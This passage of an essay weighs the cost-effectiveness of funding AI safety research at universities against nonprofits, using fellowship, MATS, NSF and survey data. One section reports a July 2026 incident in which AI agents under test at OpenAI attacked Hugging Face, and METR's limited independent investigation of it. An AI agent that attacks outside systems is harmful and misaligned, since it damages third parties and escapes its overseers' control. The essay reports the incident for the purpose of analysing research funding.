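A gift can also draw in other money. If a large funder will provide at most 60% of a group's budget, to avoid becoming its only supporter, a $400,000 gift from someone else lets the group accept another $600,000. At the rates above, the full $1 million adds three standard years, but the large funder gives up 1.2 by not spending its share elsewhere. The net gain is 1.8 standard years for $400,000, or 4.5 per $1 million. A small donor therefore achieves more by giving to such a group than if no other funder were involved.

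### Work that universities can't host

One option for private donors is to leave university funding to governments and support work that governments won't. Public agencies are comfortable funding well-known professors, model evaluations and research with an established literature. They are less likely to fund an obscure idea or a talented person without a degree. Universities also have trouble hosting some kinds of work even when money is available, such as a project that needs a team of ten engineers to start next month. If nobody else will fund such work, a donor who does can take nearly full credit for it.

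However, weak research adds very little even if no one else would have funded it, and other funders may have been right to decline an obscure idea. For example, a project with a counterfactual share of 1.0 and a quality weight of 0.2 adds less per researcher-year than one with a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5.

The stronger reply is that universities already pay for thousands of capable people, and a small grant may redirect some of them. For example, a professor with three students whose stipends are secure might switch the group to safety research for two years in return for a $200,000 grant for compute, travel and a part-time engineer. At 75% research time and a quality weight of 0.4, the students would do 1.8 standard years of work, at about $111,000 per standard year. The nonprofit in the opening comparison added a standard year for about $333,000.

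But the $111,000 estimate assumes that the grant causes the group's change of direction. If the chance of that is only one in three, the cost per standard year rises to $333,000 and the advantage disappears. Myers's results give reason to doubt that the chance is high for a professor whose usual work is far from safety. They also suggest that the change may be temporary, though four or five years is a long time in AI.

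The form of the grant affects the odds that the research would have happened anyway. A university that receives an endowment for a chair in AI safety may appoint someone it already wanted to hire and relabel existing research. If the grant is for a named project, with a particular professor and a plan that differs from the group's recent papers, the funder can much more easily check whether the money led to new work.

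The rule that donors should fund only work that universities can't host is too strict. It works for a donor who can recognize good unconventional work before others do, but a donor who knows computer science professors well may do better by finding the ones who are ready to move into safety research.

### Federal cuts and private growth

These calculations assume that university groups have other funding, but many have recently lost it. By mid-September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, had awarded 6,200 grants in the fiscal year ending September 30. It had awarded 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). The money committed fell from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion in a year.

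Part of the fall in new NSF grants may be temporary. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), which summarizes a report in *Nature*, gives two main causes. NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programs can't use. It also now pays for most grants in full at the start instead of in yearly installments. While NSF is still paying installments on old grants, it can afford fewer new ones. Once those installments end, the same budget should support about as many new grants a year as before.

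AI may also have been cut less than other fields, although neither article gives a figure for computer science. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of the $1 billion is for a program that supports areas such as advanced materials and AI. In the social and behavioral sciences, new awards fell to about 11% of their usual number, and those still made were mostly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making.

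In August, NSF announced 12 new funding calls worth over $1.5 billion, in computing systems and other fields, but the money depends on Congress, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that the congressional committees that set NSF's budget kept defending it even as it lost standing in the executive branch. Widder has spent his career making the case for NSF, but if he is right, a donor should plan for a gap in NSF funding of a few years rather than a permanent loss.

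During such a gap, professors are less likely to find other funding for the same work. If the chance that they do falls from 30% to 10%, the $1 million grant in the earlier table adds 2.6 standard years instead of 2.0. Professors who have lost their usual funder also give up less by changing topic, so redirecting them probably costs less. But they also have more reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

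Short grants can be particularly good value when public money is late. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that NIH spent its full budget in both 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards and took longer over them. As a result, institutions often didn't know until late in the year which grants they would get. Suppose a similar delay leaves a fourth-year safety student without pay for six months. Support costs about $50,000, and without it the student has a 30% chance of leaving, which would lose two years of research, or 0.72 standard years. The grant therefore adds an expected 0.22 standard years, at about $230,000 per standard year, if the public money does arrive.

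Private funding for AI safety has moved in the opposite direction. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250 million to $600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion by next year. That may be low, given how much Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, according to Stan.

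When there are more donors, a good project is more likely to get funded without the grant, and fewer of the best projects are left to fund. In the displacement example, suppose the chance of another safety donor rises from 60% to 80% and that donor's next choice adds 1.5 standard years instead of 2. The value of the $1 million gift then falls from 2.4 standard years to 1.8. This affects nonprofits most, because safety donors are their main source of money. Together with the federal cuts, it makes funding universities more cost-effective relative to funding nonprofits.

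Berger's $40 billion projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. A donor whose wealth comes from elsewhere might hold some money back, because it would be worth far more to nonprofits after a fall in AI share prices.

### Where independent groups are hard to fund

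In China, the law limits the choice between universities and nonprofits, regardless of cost-effectiveness. ChinaTalk describes two laws from 2016. The Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and requires charities to register and accept government supervision. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it in China.

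Chinese donors haven't filled the gap in AI safety funding. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly for established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion in the US. Independent safety work has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk. The first $1 million for a good independent group would therefore have a counterfactual share close to 1.0, but a foreign donor may have no practical way to deliver it.

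Most of the work happens in universities and state-backed institutions instead. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, and it also develops its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes started in 2025 with no staff or budget of its own, as a network of people who already had jobs at places such as Tsinghua University.

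A donor who can find an approved way to give would probably add more by supporting PhD students than by funding a large state-backed laboratory. ChinaTalk calls the PhD path underfunded. The laboratory already has public money for safety, and could respond to a gift by moving some of that money to model development.

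## Training the next researchers

A grant that pays for a PhD student buys some research now and a trained researcher later. The student's work after graduating could easily be worth more, because it may continue for decades. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* values an average graduate's year at almost seven times a student's.

A professor also teaches courses and supervises undergraduates and visitors whom the grant doesn't pay for. Some of these people go on to train others. Dorsa Sadigh did her PhD with CHAI, the safety group at Berkeley, and became a professor at Stanford. Her student Erdem Biyik later went to CHAI as a postdoc and is now a professor at the University of Southern California.

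A donor who pays for one more student can't take credit for all the other researchers the professor trains. The professor would have taught the same courses anyway, and may have less time for undergraduates once the new student arrives. A grant adds to this wider training mainly when it leads a professor to take up safety research, keeps a safety group open or helps someone become a professor.

The same caution applies to the student's own career, where only the difference counts:

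> later research the grant caused = (chance of working in safety with the grant − chance without it) × years of later work × value of each year

Suppose a student has a 60% chance of going on to ten years of safety work, each worth one standard year, and would have had a 45% chance without the grant. The expected later work is six standard years, of which the grant caused 1.5. People who apply to a safety group usually care about safety already, so the second chance is rarely close to zero. (The formula leaves out one real benefit, which is that someone who would have entered the field anyway may do better work after a PhD.)

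### Where CHAI's students went

CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former PhD students and their current jobs.

| Current job | Former PhD students | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit | 5 | FAR AI (2), Center for AI Safety, METR, MATS |
| AI company | 5 | Google DeepMind (2), OpenAI (2), Meta |
| Professor | 3 | Stanford, MIT, Princeton |
| Elsewhere | 2 | A self-driving car company and a startup |

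Seven of the 15 have jobs that are plainly about safety: the five at nonprofits, Rohin Shah on Google DeepMind's safety team and Sam Toyer on OpenAI's. The total is ten if we include the three professors, whose research includes safe robots and how machines can learn what people want. So about half to two thirds stayed in safety, perhaps more depending on what the other three company researchers do. The sample is tiny, and CHAI compiled it itself. Parts of it are also old, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell's entry, which still describes his start at MIT in July 2021 as a future event.

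A third of these graduates now work at nonprofits that compete with universities for donations. Adam Gleave founded one of them, FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks directs another, the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofits did not pay for these researchers' doctorates.

Counting only graduates' first jobs would miss later moves out of universities. The three graduates listed in CHAI (2020) went to MIT, Princeton and DeepMind and still work there. The two listed in CHAI (2021) took postdocs at Cornell Tech and Stanford, but both have since left, one for FAR AI and the other to run a startup.

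Shah's career shows how hard it is to say what a research group caused. He began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, which is about getting computers to write programs. When he joined CHAI in his fourth year, he was already convinced that building safe AI was important, and CHAI gave him somewhere to work on it. A donor who supported him from then on would have paid for about half of his PhD and got all of its safety research.

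CHAI's rate probably doesn't apply to an ordinary AI group. BAIR (2026), an announcement from Berkeley's much larger AI lab, lists safety as one of many fields this year's PhD graduates work in, alongside robotics, computer vision and healthcare.

### Fellowships that pay the student

Some donors have chosen students directly instead of leaving the choice to a professor. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, and its page for the 2021 class, give the cost of each class.

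| Class | Students | Applicants | Total over five years | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | More than 397 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |

The average is about $258,000 per student, half of what a donor would now pay for five years at MIT. Prices have risen since then, and not every fellow was a new student.

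Open Philanthropy picked the fellows mainly for their ability in machine learning and their interest in AI's long-term effects. Catherine, who worked on its technical AI program, wrote that they were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. That leaves more room for a fellowship to change what someone works on, but also more chance that they carry on as before. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a broad mandate to think about which research was most valuable, without setting their topics, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

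The Vitalik Buterin fellowships are more explicitly about safety. Through them, the Future of Life Institute offered PhD students five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year for living expenses and a $10,000 research fund. The PhD and postdoctoral fellowships are both now closed to applications. Other donors still run similar schemes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applicants.

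Neither of the two older fellowships seems to have published how many of its fellows stayed in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact", but a donor can't work out a retention rate from that. Either funder could probably calculate the rate from public profiles in a few days, and anyone thinking of copying the fellowships should ask for it first.

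Even a good tally of fellows' careers could overstate what the fellowships achieved. Gleave would count as a major success because he founded a safety nonprofit, but he joined Open Philanthropy's 2022 class in his fifth year at Berkeley, so the fellowship can't have caused much of his success. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute also split the cost of some fellows, so both funders could count the same person.

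### Twelve weeks instead of five years

MATS, a nonprofit, matches newcomers with experienced researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. In its 12-week summer 2026 program, MATS gave each fellow $15,000, a $12,000 compute budget, housing and meals. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, up from the $35,000 Kidd quoted for summer 2025.

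A week of MATS costs a donor about $3,400, compared with roughly $2,000 for a week of an MIT student's PhD. MATS is cheaper per person because it lasts only 12 weeks. Five years at MIT would cost $529,000, enough to fund 13 MATS places. Those 13 people would do about three years of full-time research between them. The PhD student would do a similar amount, 3.75 years, but could take on ambitious projects that rarely fit into 12 weeks.

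The MATS price probably leaves out much of the mentors' time, because most mentors have jobs elsewhere. That time is scarce. In the winter 2023–24 program, 20 mentors supervised 63 people, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Alumni reported that the least useful mentors generally had very little time or experience.

Kidd says that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organization or team. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 49% of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which could range from well-funded research to unpaid work between jobs. Only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable.

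But only 46% of alumni answered. The true share would be 36% if everyone else had left the field, and 90% if everyone else had stayed. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since an outside estimate that didn't depend on replies was similar. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% of the fellows were still in AI safety. He judged this quickly, partly with AI tools and with no formal definition of safety work. He also estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

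These rates are higher than CHAI's, but the difference is only weak evidence about which training works better. Most people apply to MATS because they have already decided to try safety research, and most of its alumni have had only a few years to leave the field.

### How much the training caused

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers. It screens applicants for research skill and technical ability, so many of the people it accepts would have done well without it, as MATS acknowledges. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 responses, MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

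Respondents to that survey also said how MATS had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Resumes and references help the person who has them more than they help the field, because they may only help one good candidate get a safety job ahead of another.

The new organizations that MATS has helped create are a better argument for funding it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. One or two cases like that could justify the cost of many fellowships that had no effect.

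Different programs often claim the same successes. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. MATS lists Theorem among the startups its alumni co-founded, but Theorem's founders also credit their earlier $1 million grant.

Universities and short programs also share credit for the researchers they train. Of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 20% already had a PhD. Hobbhahn paused his PhD to join MATS, another fellow took an idea from MATS back to his PhD at Imperial College London, and a third was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford. Daniel Filan moved from CHAI to managing research at MATS. MATS has more people able to do research after three months because of universities, and it gave some students a safety mentor they would never have found otherwise.

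Survey evidence suggests that people enter the field because of something earlier and cheaper than university or nonprofit research training. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, where its author, Asya, works on the team that funds this kind of work. The survey asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%. These are student clubs and reading groups, which a research grant to a professor doesn't pay for. PhD programs and academic supervisors were not among the common answers, and only six people named MATS, which was then new.

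The respondents were people Coefficient Giving already considered promising, so the survey missed anyone the clubs failed to persuade. Still, it suggests that a PhD mostly makes people better at safety research and does less to draw them into the field. If so, the 15-point difference assumed earlier may be too high, and more of a PhD's value would come from improving the work of people already committed to safety.

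If funding a PhD raises the student's chance of a safety career by 15 percentage points, 13 MATS places would add as many researchers by raising each fellow's chance by just over one point, which is a small increase. But someone else would then have to pay the fellows, and probably continue training them, before most could lead a project.

MATS could produce a much better estimate by comparing applicants just above and just below its cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did for medical grants. Its mentors rank candidates, make offers to the top ones and put others on a waitlist. Looking up the waitlisted applicants two years later would show how many entered AI safety without the program. The same method could be used for the PhD fellowships, which have hundreds of rejected applicants. A large donor could reasonably make this comparison a condition of the next grant.

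### A PhD that ends in 2032

A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes five years will graduate in 2032. CHAI lists both a start and an end year for 13 of its former students, and those students took between four and seven years, with an average of five and a half.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, expected automated AI research around 2028 to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed that spring, gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so it implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

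The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because AI could take over AI research long before it could do every desk job. Neither forecast directly estimates when another human safety researcher would stop adding much, which is the date that matters for a five-year grant. People may still need to choose problems and check results after agents run most of the experiments.

The table gives results for several dates, using the research time and 0.4 quality weight assumed earlier for students. Each calendar year after graduation counts as 0.15 standard years, based on the 15-point difference. The calculation attributes all of the student's own research to the grant and doesn't discount later work.

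| Human research stops adding much in autumn of | Standard years during the PhD | Later standard years the grant caused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2035 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2050 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

A standard year costs about $126,000 with the 2050 date. With the 2030 date, it costs $394,000 if the donor pays year by year and can stop, or nearly $680,000 if the donor has already paid for all five years. A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely should expect 2.5 standard years, most of them from the 2050 case. But if AI arrives early, research done before 2030 may be worth far more than research in an ordinary year, which favors funding people who can already do it.

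Some people in the field see less value in lengthy training if advanced AI is close. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028, would already give less priority to the early stages of training. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech advised people with very short timelines against working their way up through academia, but added that if we have 100 years, academia will matter a great deal even if it is badly inefficient.

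The usual reply is that students do research from their first years. Another LessWrong commenter argued that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, especially with AI models to help. Hadfield-Menell, for example, started his PhD in 2013 and in 2016 published a formal account of how a robot could learn what a person wants by working with them. A year later, his "off-switch game" paper showed that a robot unsure of what its user wants is more likely to let itself be switched off. He did not graduate until 2020.

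But on the same schedule, a student who starts in 2027 would publish the first of those papers in 2030. The reply is convincing to a donor who expects AI research to need people well into the 2030s, but not very convincing to one who expects it to be automated in 2028.

Students can also leave a PhD early. Lawrence Chan had joined METR, which measures what AI models can do, by January 2023 without finishing his Berkeley PhD, and one MATS alumnus planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. A student who sees automation coming in 2029 can do the same, with two years of training. Donors have less flexibility, because a good applicant may turn down a place with only one year of guaranteed funding.

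Donors who expect automation soon can instead support people further along in their careers. MATS plans a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. At a university, supporting a fourth-year student for two years from autumn 2027 would cost about $202,000. This would buy 0.7 standard years by 2029, at roughly $280,000 per standard year, and the trained researcher would be available before 2030. However, a fourth-year student who already works on safety would probably have stayed in the field without the grant.

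## Academic standing and influence on policy

A donor might pay extra for university research because people may take a finding more seriously when it comes from a professor. Leech wrote in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the average academic has hundreds of students, serious opportunities to affect policy, and some influence on how their whole field regards alignment. He left all of this out of his model because he wanted a lower bound.

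The claim combines three benefits, each of which needs different evidence. Other researchers may start to take safety seriously, governments and the public may trust the findings, and results may last longer because experts have checked them and anyone can read them.

### Other researchers' attitudes

If university grants make safety research more respectable, the recipients' colleagues should become more likely to take it up. A funder could test this by comparing departments that won a safety grant with departments that narrowly missed one, counting how many other professors in each publish on safety five years later. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from opinion surveys.

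In 2019, Zhang and Anderljung (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About two thirds thought that AI safety research should have higher priority. In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, the share who thought so was 49% in 2016 and 70% in 2023. Most of the rise seems to have come by 2019, well before ChatGPT made AI risk a common topic. This timing is consistent with respected academics having changed their colleagues' minds, but work published by safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and rapid progress in AI capabilities could also explain the rise.

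Academics can agree with a survey question about safety without working on it, however. If 1% of the academics in Leech's estimate had moved to safety full-time, they would number 840 to 1,030, more than the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025. Leech noted that famous researchers often gave only verbal support. He still expected ordinary academic incentives, such as prestige and following the leaders of a field, to produce much more safety research in time. One commenter found it plausible that companies would take up the subject and academia never would.

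### Whom the public trusts

The best test would be to show people the same safety finding and tell some that it came from a university and others that it came from a nonprofit. The available surveys instead cover opinions of institutions in general.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,000 US adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, the two most trusted groups, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Nonprofits and technology companies were trusted slightly less. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Zhang and Dafoe worked, reported that the average respondent did not have "a fair amount of confidence" in any group.

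*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In advanced economies, about 85% had moderate or high confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64% for big technology companies and 58% for governments. The share with high confidence was 50% for universities and 30% for big technology companies. In emerging economies, universities led the companies by only 88% to 84%.

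Universities clearly do better than companies and governments in these results, at least in rich countries. But the Melbourne survey had no questions about nonprofits, so a donor can't use it to compare them with universities.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults, asked about trust in both university and nonprofit AI researchers. Its summary of whom people trust for guidance on AI safety lists university researchers first, then international bodies, then nonprofit researchers. A fifth of respondents trusted nobody. The 15% who knew least about what AI can already do trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers, and AI companies' executives and engineers equally. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which presents the poll, reports that 69% chose AI researchers or international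 bodies. That figure combines university and nonprofit researchers, so it doesn't show the difference in trust between them.

Other polls measured trust in people rather than institutions. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, and 36% trusted Congress. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies. Both "independent scientists" and "independent experts" could describe nonprofit researchers as easily as professors.

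Some results are less favorable to academics. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measures net trust in institutions to use AI responsibly, which is the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them. Schools and universities scored −3, compared with −14 for AI companies. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports average trustworthiness ratings of 2.97 for AI scientists, about 3.6 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists. The rating for AI scientists barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Professors who work on AI safety are also AI scientists, so public trust in science may extend to them only partly.

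Several of these polls have backers with a stake in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The Washington AI Network released its poll on the day of its gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Advice to governments

Governments' actions are better evidence of academics' standing than opinion polls are. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. Governments that disagree about AI policy probably found it easier to accept a leading academic as chair than the head of a nonprofit with a known position.

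Bengio had already won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, before governments chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report. A grant for two PhD students doesn't give a professor that kind of influence. A grant might help a professor who is already close to having it, for example by paying for a postdoc to draft evidence for a parliamentary committee. Bengio also founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025, so he evidently saw some advantage in working outside a university.

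The report's existence shows that governments will ask academics for advice. To show that governments act on that advice, we would need to find laws or safety tests that they would have written differently without it.

### Peer review

In peer review, other experts read a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. If peer review makes safety results more reliable, reviewers should agree about which papers are sound, and accepted papers should hold up better than similar unreviewed work.

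Peer reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Acceptance is therefore a weak guide to a paper's quality, although reviewers can improve a paper by finding an error or asking for a missing experiment.

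Nonprofit researchers don't have to publish, but they can submit papers to the same conferences as university researchers. A donor who values peer review can make submission a condition of a nonprofit's grant. If writing up the work takes 15% of a project's time, as assumed earlier, meeting this condition costs about $150,000 of a $1 million grant.

Peer review is also slow. NeurIPS takes about four months to decide on a paper, which is too long for a government that needs to respond to an incident. Nonprofits can publish first and let outsiders criticize the work afterward, as happened in the summer of 2026.

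### The nonprofits that OpenAI let in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three researchers from nonprofits rather than universities examine what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was working under contract for METR.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its investigators spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free model use worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis.

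METR's planned visit to OpenAI was only two days. METR listed gaps in its early drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data, which led METR to revise the drafts substantially. This process served some of the purposes of peer review but took weeks instead of months. METR published its findings 44 days after the last events it examined.

OpenAI's choice of investigators is the strongest evidence that a research group doesn't need a university's name to be credible. OpenAI had reason to choose people whom outsiders would believe, and it chose people known for studying how AI agents behave. Forlini (2026) called the two nonprofits "independent research firms" in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Coefficient Giving mentions Greenblatt's part in the investigation when it explains its support for Redwood.

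Nonprofits may also be better placed to carry out independent investigations. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and its team was on site that evening. A day earlier, METR had published a list of what an independent investigation should cover, and six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI closely matched that list. A professor who wasn't teaching that week could have come as quickly, but would have needed the same expertise and staff who could set aside their other work.

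However, the investigation agreement excluded questions that a regulator would ask: how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The team couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete records, staff interviews and tests on the training data.

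There was so much data that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and it found that the agents made mistakes a careful person would have avoided. It expects that some errors remain. Peer reviewers couldn't have checked most of this, because the records belong to OpenAI.

### Who pays, and what they can ask for

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US.

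METR acknowledges that it was under pressure because its work depends on good relations with companies and it didn't want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. METR refuses payment, but that doesn't remove this influence, because a company can also withhold access.

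A university might have refused some of these terms, though OpenAI could then have worked with someone else. Many US universities reject contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, but they often let the sponsor remove its own confidential information before publication. OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information is broader than that.

Universities also take money from AI companies. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project will probably pay for academic work. A professor funded by a company, or a student who hopes to work there, has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with it.

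The public may not object much to industry funding for AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults. About 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 24% opposed it, while 46.5% supported federal funding and 32% opposed it. But the survey had no question about whether people would believe a safety test paid for by the company being tested.

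Universities and nonprofits also share donors. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start CHAI in 2016, but it probably has more influence over Redwood because it is Redwood's main funder. A tenured professor keeps a salary if a donor leaves, while a nonprofit's staff may lose theirs. In both settings, a donor can shape research by choosing what to fund, without asking anyone to change a result.

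University affiliation is a poor test of a research group's independence. A donor can learn more by asking the group what share of its budget comes from its largest funder, who can delay or edit its publications, and whether it has ever published something a funder or a company disliked.

### Putting a limit on the value

The dollar value of academic standing is hard to estimate because the benefits reach organizations other than the one funded. If a Stanford professor makes safety research more respectable, METR may find it easier to hire, and government officials may be more likely to read Redwood's next report. A donor who funds only nonprofits would then benefit from the professor's work without having funded it.

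The next grant probably also adds less to the field's academic standing than earlier ones did. In 2015, a few university grants could show skeptical computer scientists that safety was a real research topic. In 2020, Leech wrote that the subject had moved from the fringe of the internet into great universities. Governments now commission reports on it, so one more professor makes less difference. More academic interest could do some harm. Leech worried that researchers with short-term interests might crowd out those working on long-term problems.

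A donor can still ask how large the benefit would have to be to change the decision:

> extra standing needed = standard years the nonprofit grant adds − standard years the university grant adds

In the opening comparison, a $1 million grant added three standard years of research at the nonprofit and two at the university. These figures exclude the value of each institution's standing. For the two grants to be equally cost-effective, the university's standing would have to be worth one standard year more than the nonprofit's, or about $333,000 at the nonprofit's cost per year.

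The next table shows the same calculation for other gaps. The last column is for the case where standing matters through a rare policy success worth 50 standard years, such as a government adopting a much better safety test. All the amounts are illustrative. Counting training would lower the thresholds if the university trains more people.

| University research added per $1 million | Nonprofit research added per $1 million | Extra standing needed | Extra chance of a policy success needed |
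|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 standard years | 3.0 standard years | 0.5 | 1 percentage point |
| 2.0 standard years | 3.0 standard years | 1.0 | 2 percentage points |
| 1.0 standard year | 3.0 standard years | 2.0 | 4 percentage points |

A difference of two percentage points means that one in every fifty such university grants would lead to a policy success that the nonprofit grant would not have produced. A donor can ask whether the last fifty university grants produced one. If governments and companies already consult the nonprofit, the university grant could have a lower chance of policy success.

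Another way to set a limit is to start from the whole field. Suppose that universities' standing makes 600 safety researchers 10% more effective, adding 60 standard years a year, and that university safety research costs $100 million a year. Each $1 million then adds 0.6 standard years on average. If the next $1 million adds a third as much, it adds 0.2, too little to close any of the gaps in the table. To close the middle gap, standing would have to make everyone in the field 50% more effective.

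The same 10% would have been worth more per dollar in a smaller field. With 110 researchers and perhaps $5 million a year of university spending, it averages 2.2 standard years per $1 million. A donor in 2016 could reasonably have paid a large premium for a professor's reputation, but that premium is harder to justify in 2026.

A funder shouldn't pay more for academic standing than it would cost to get it another way. The nonprofit in the opening comparison could spend 15% of its time writing papers for peer review and still add 2.55 standard years, compared with the university's two. It could also pay two professors $10,000 each to review its most important report and publish their comments. A skeptical official could then check those comments, though the nonprofit would still lack a university's name.

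## One published model, worked through and altered

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that runs the shared GPU cluster, had a model built that measures a research scientist and a PhD student in the same unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses it mainly to rate four student programs, with the scientist and the PhD student as baselines.

The inputs come from surveys of practitioners and the judgment of the Center's staff. The post calls them "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and says most began with a moment's thought. The Center also employs scientists, so it has an interest in results that favor them. However, its own discontinued safety course for undergraduates scored lower than either baseline.

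Longview Philanthropy helps people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. In a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, one of its advisers says Longview also uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's.

### The unit and the formula

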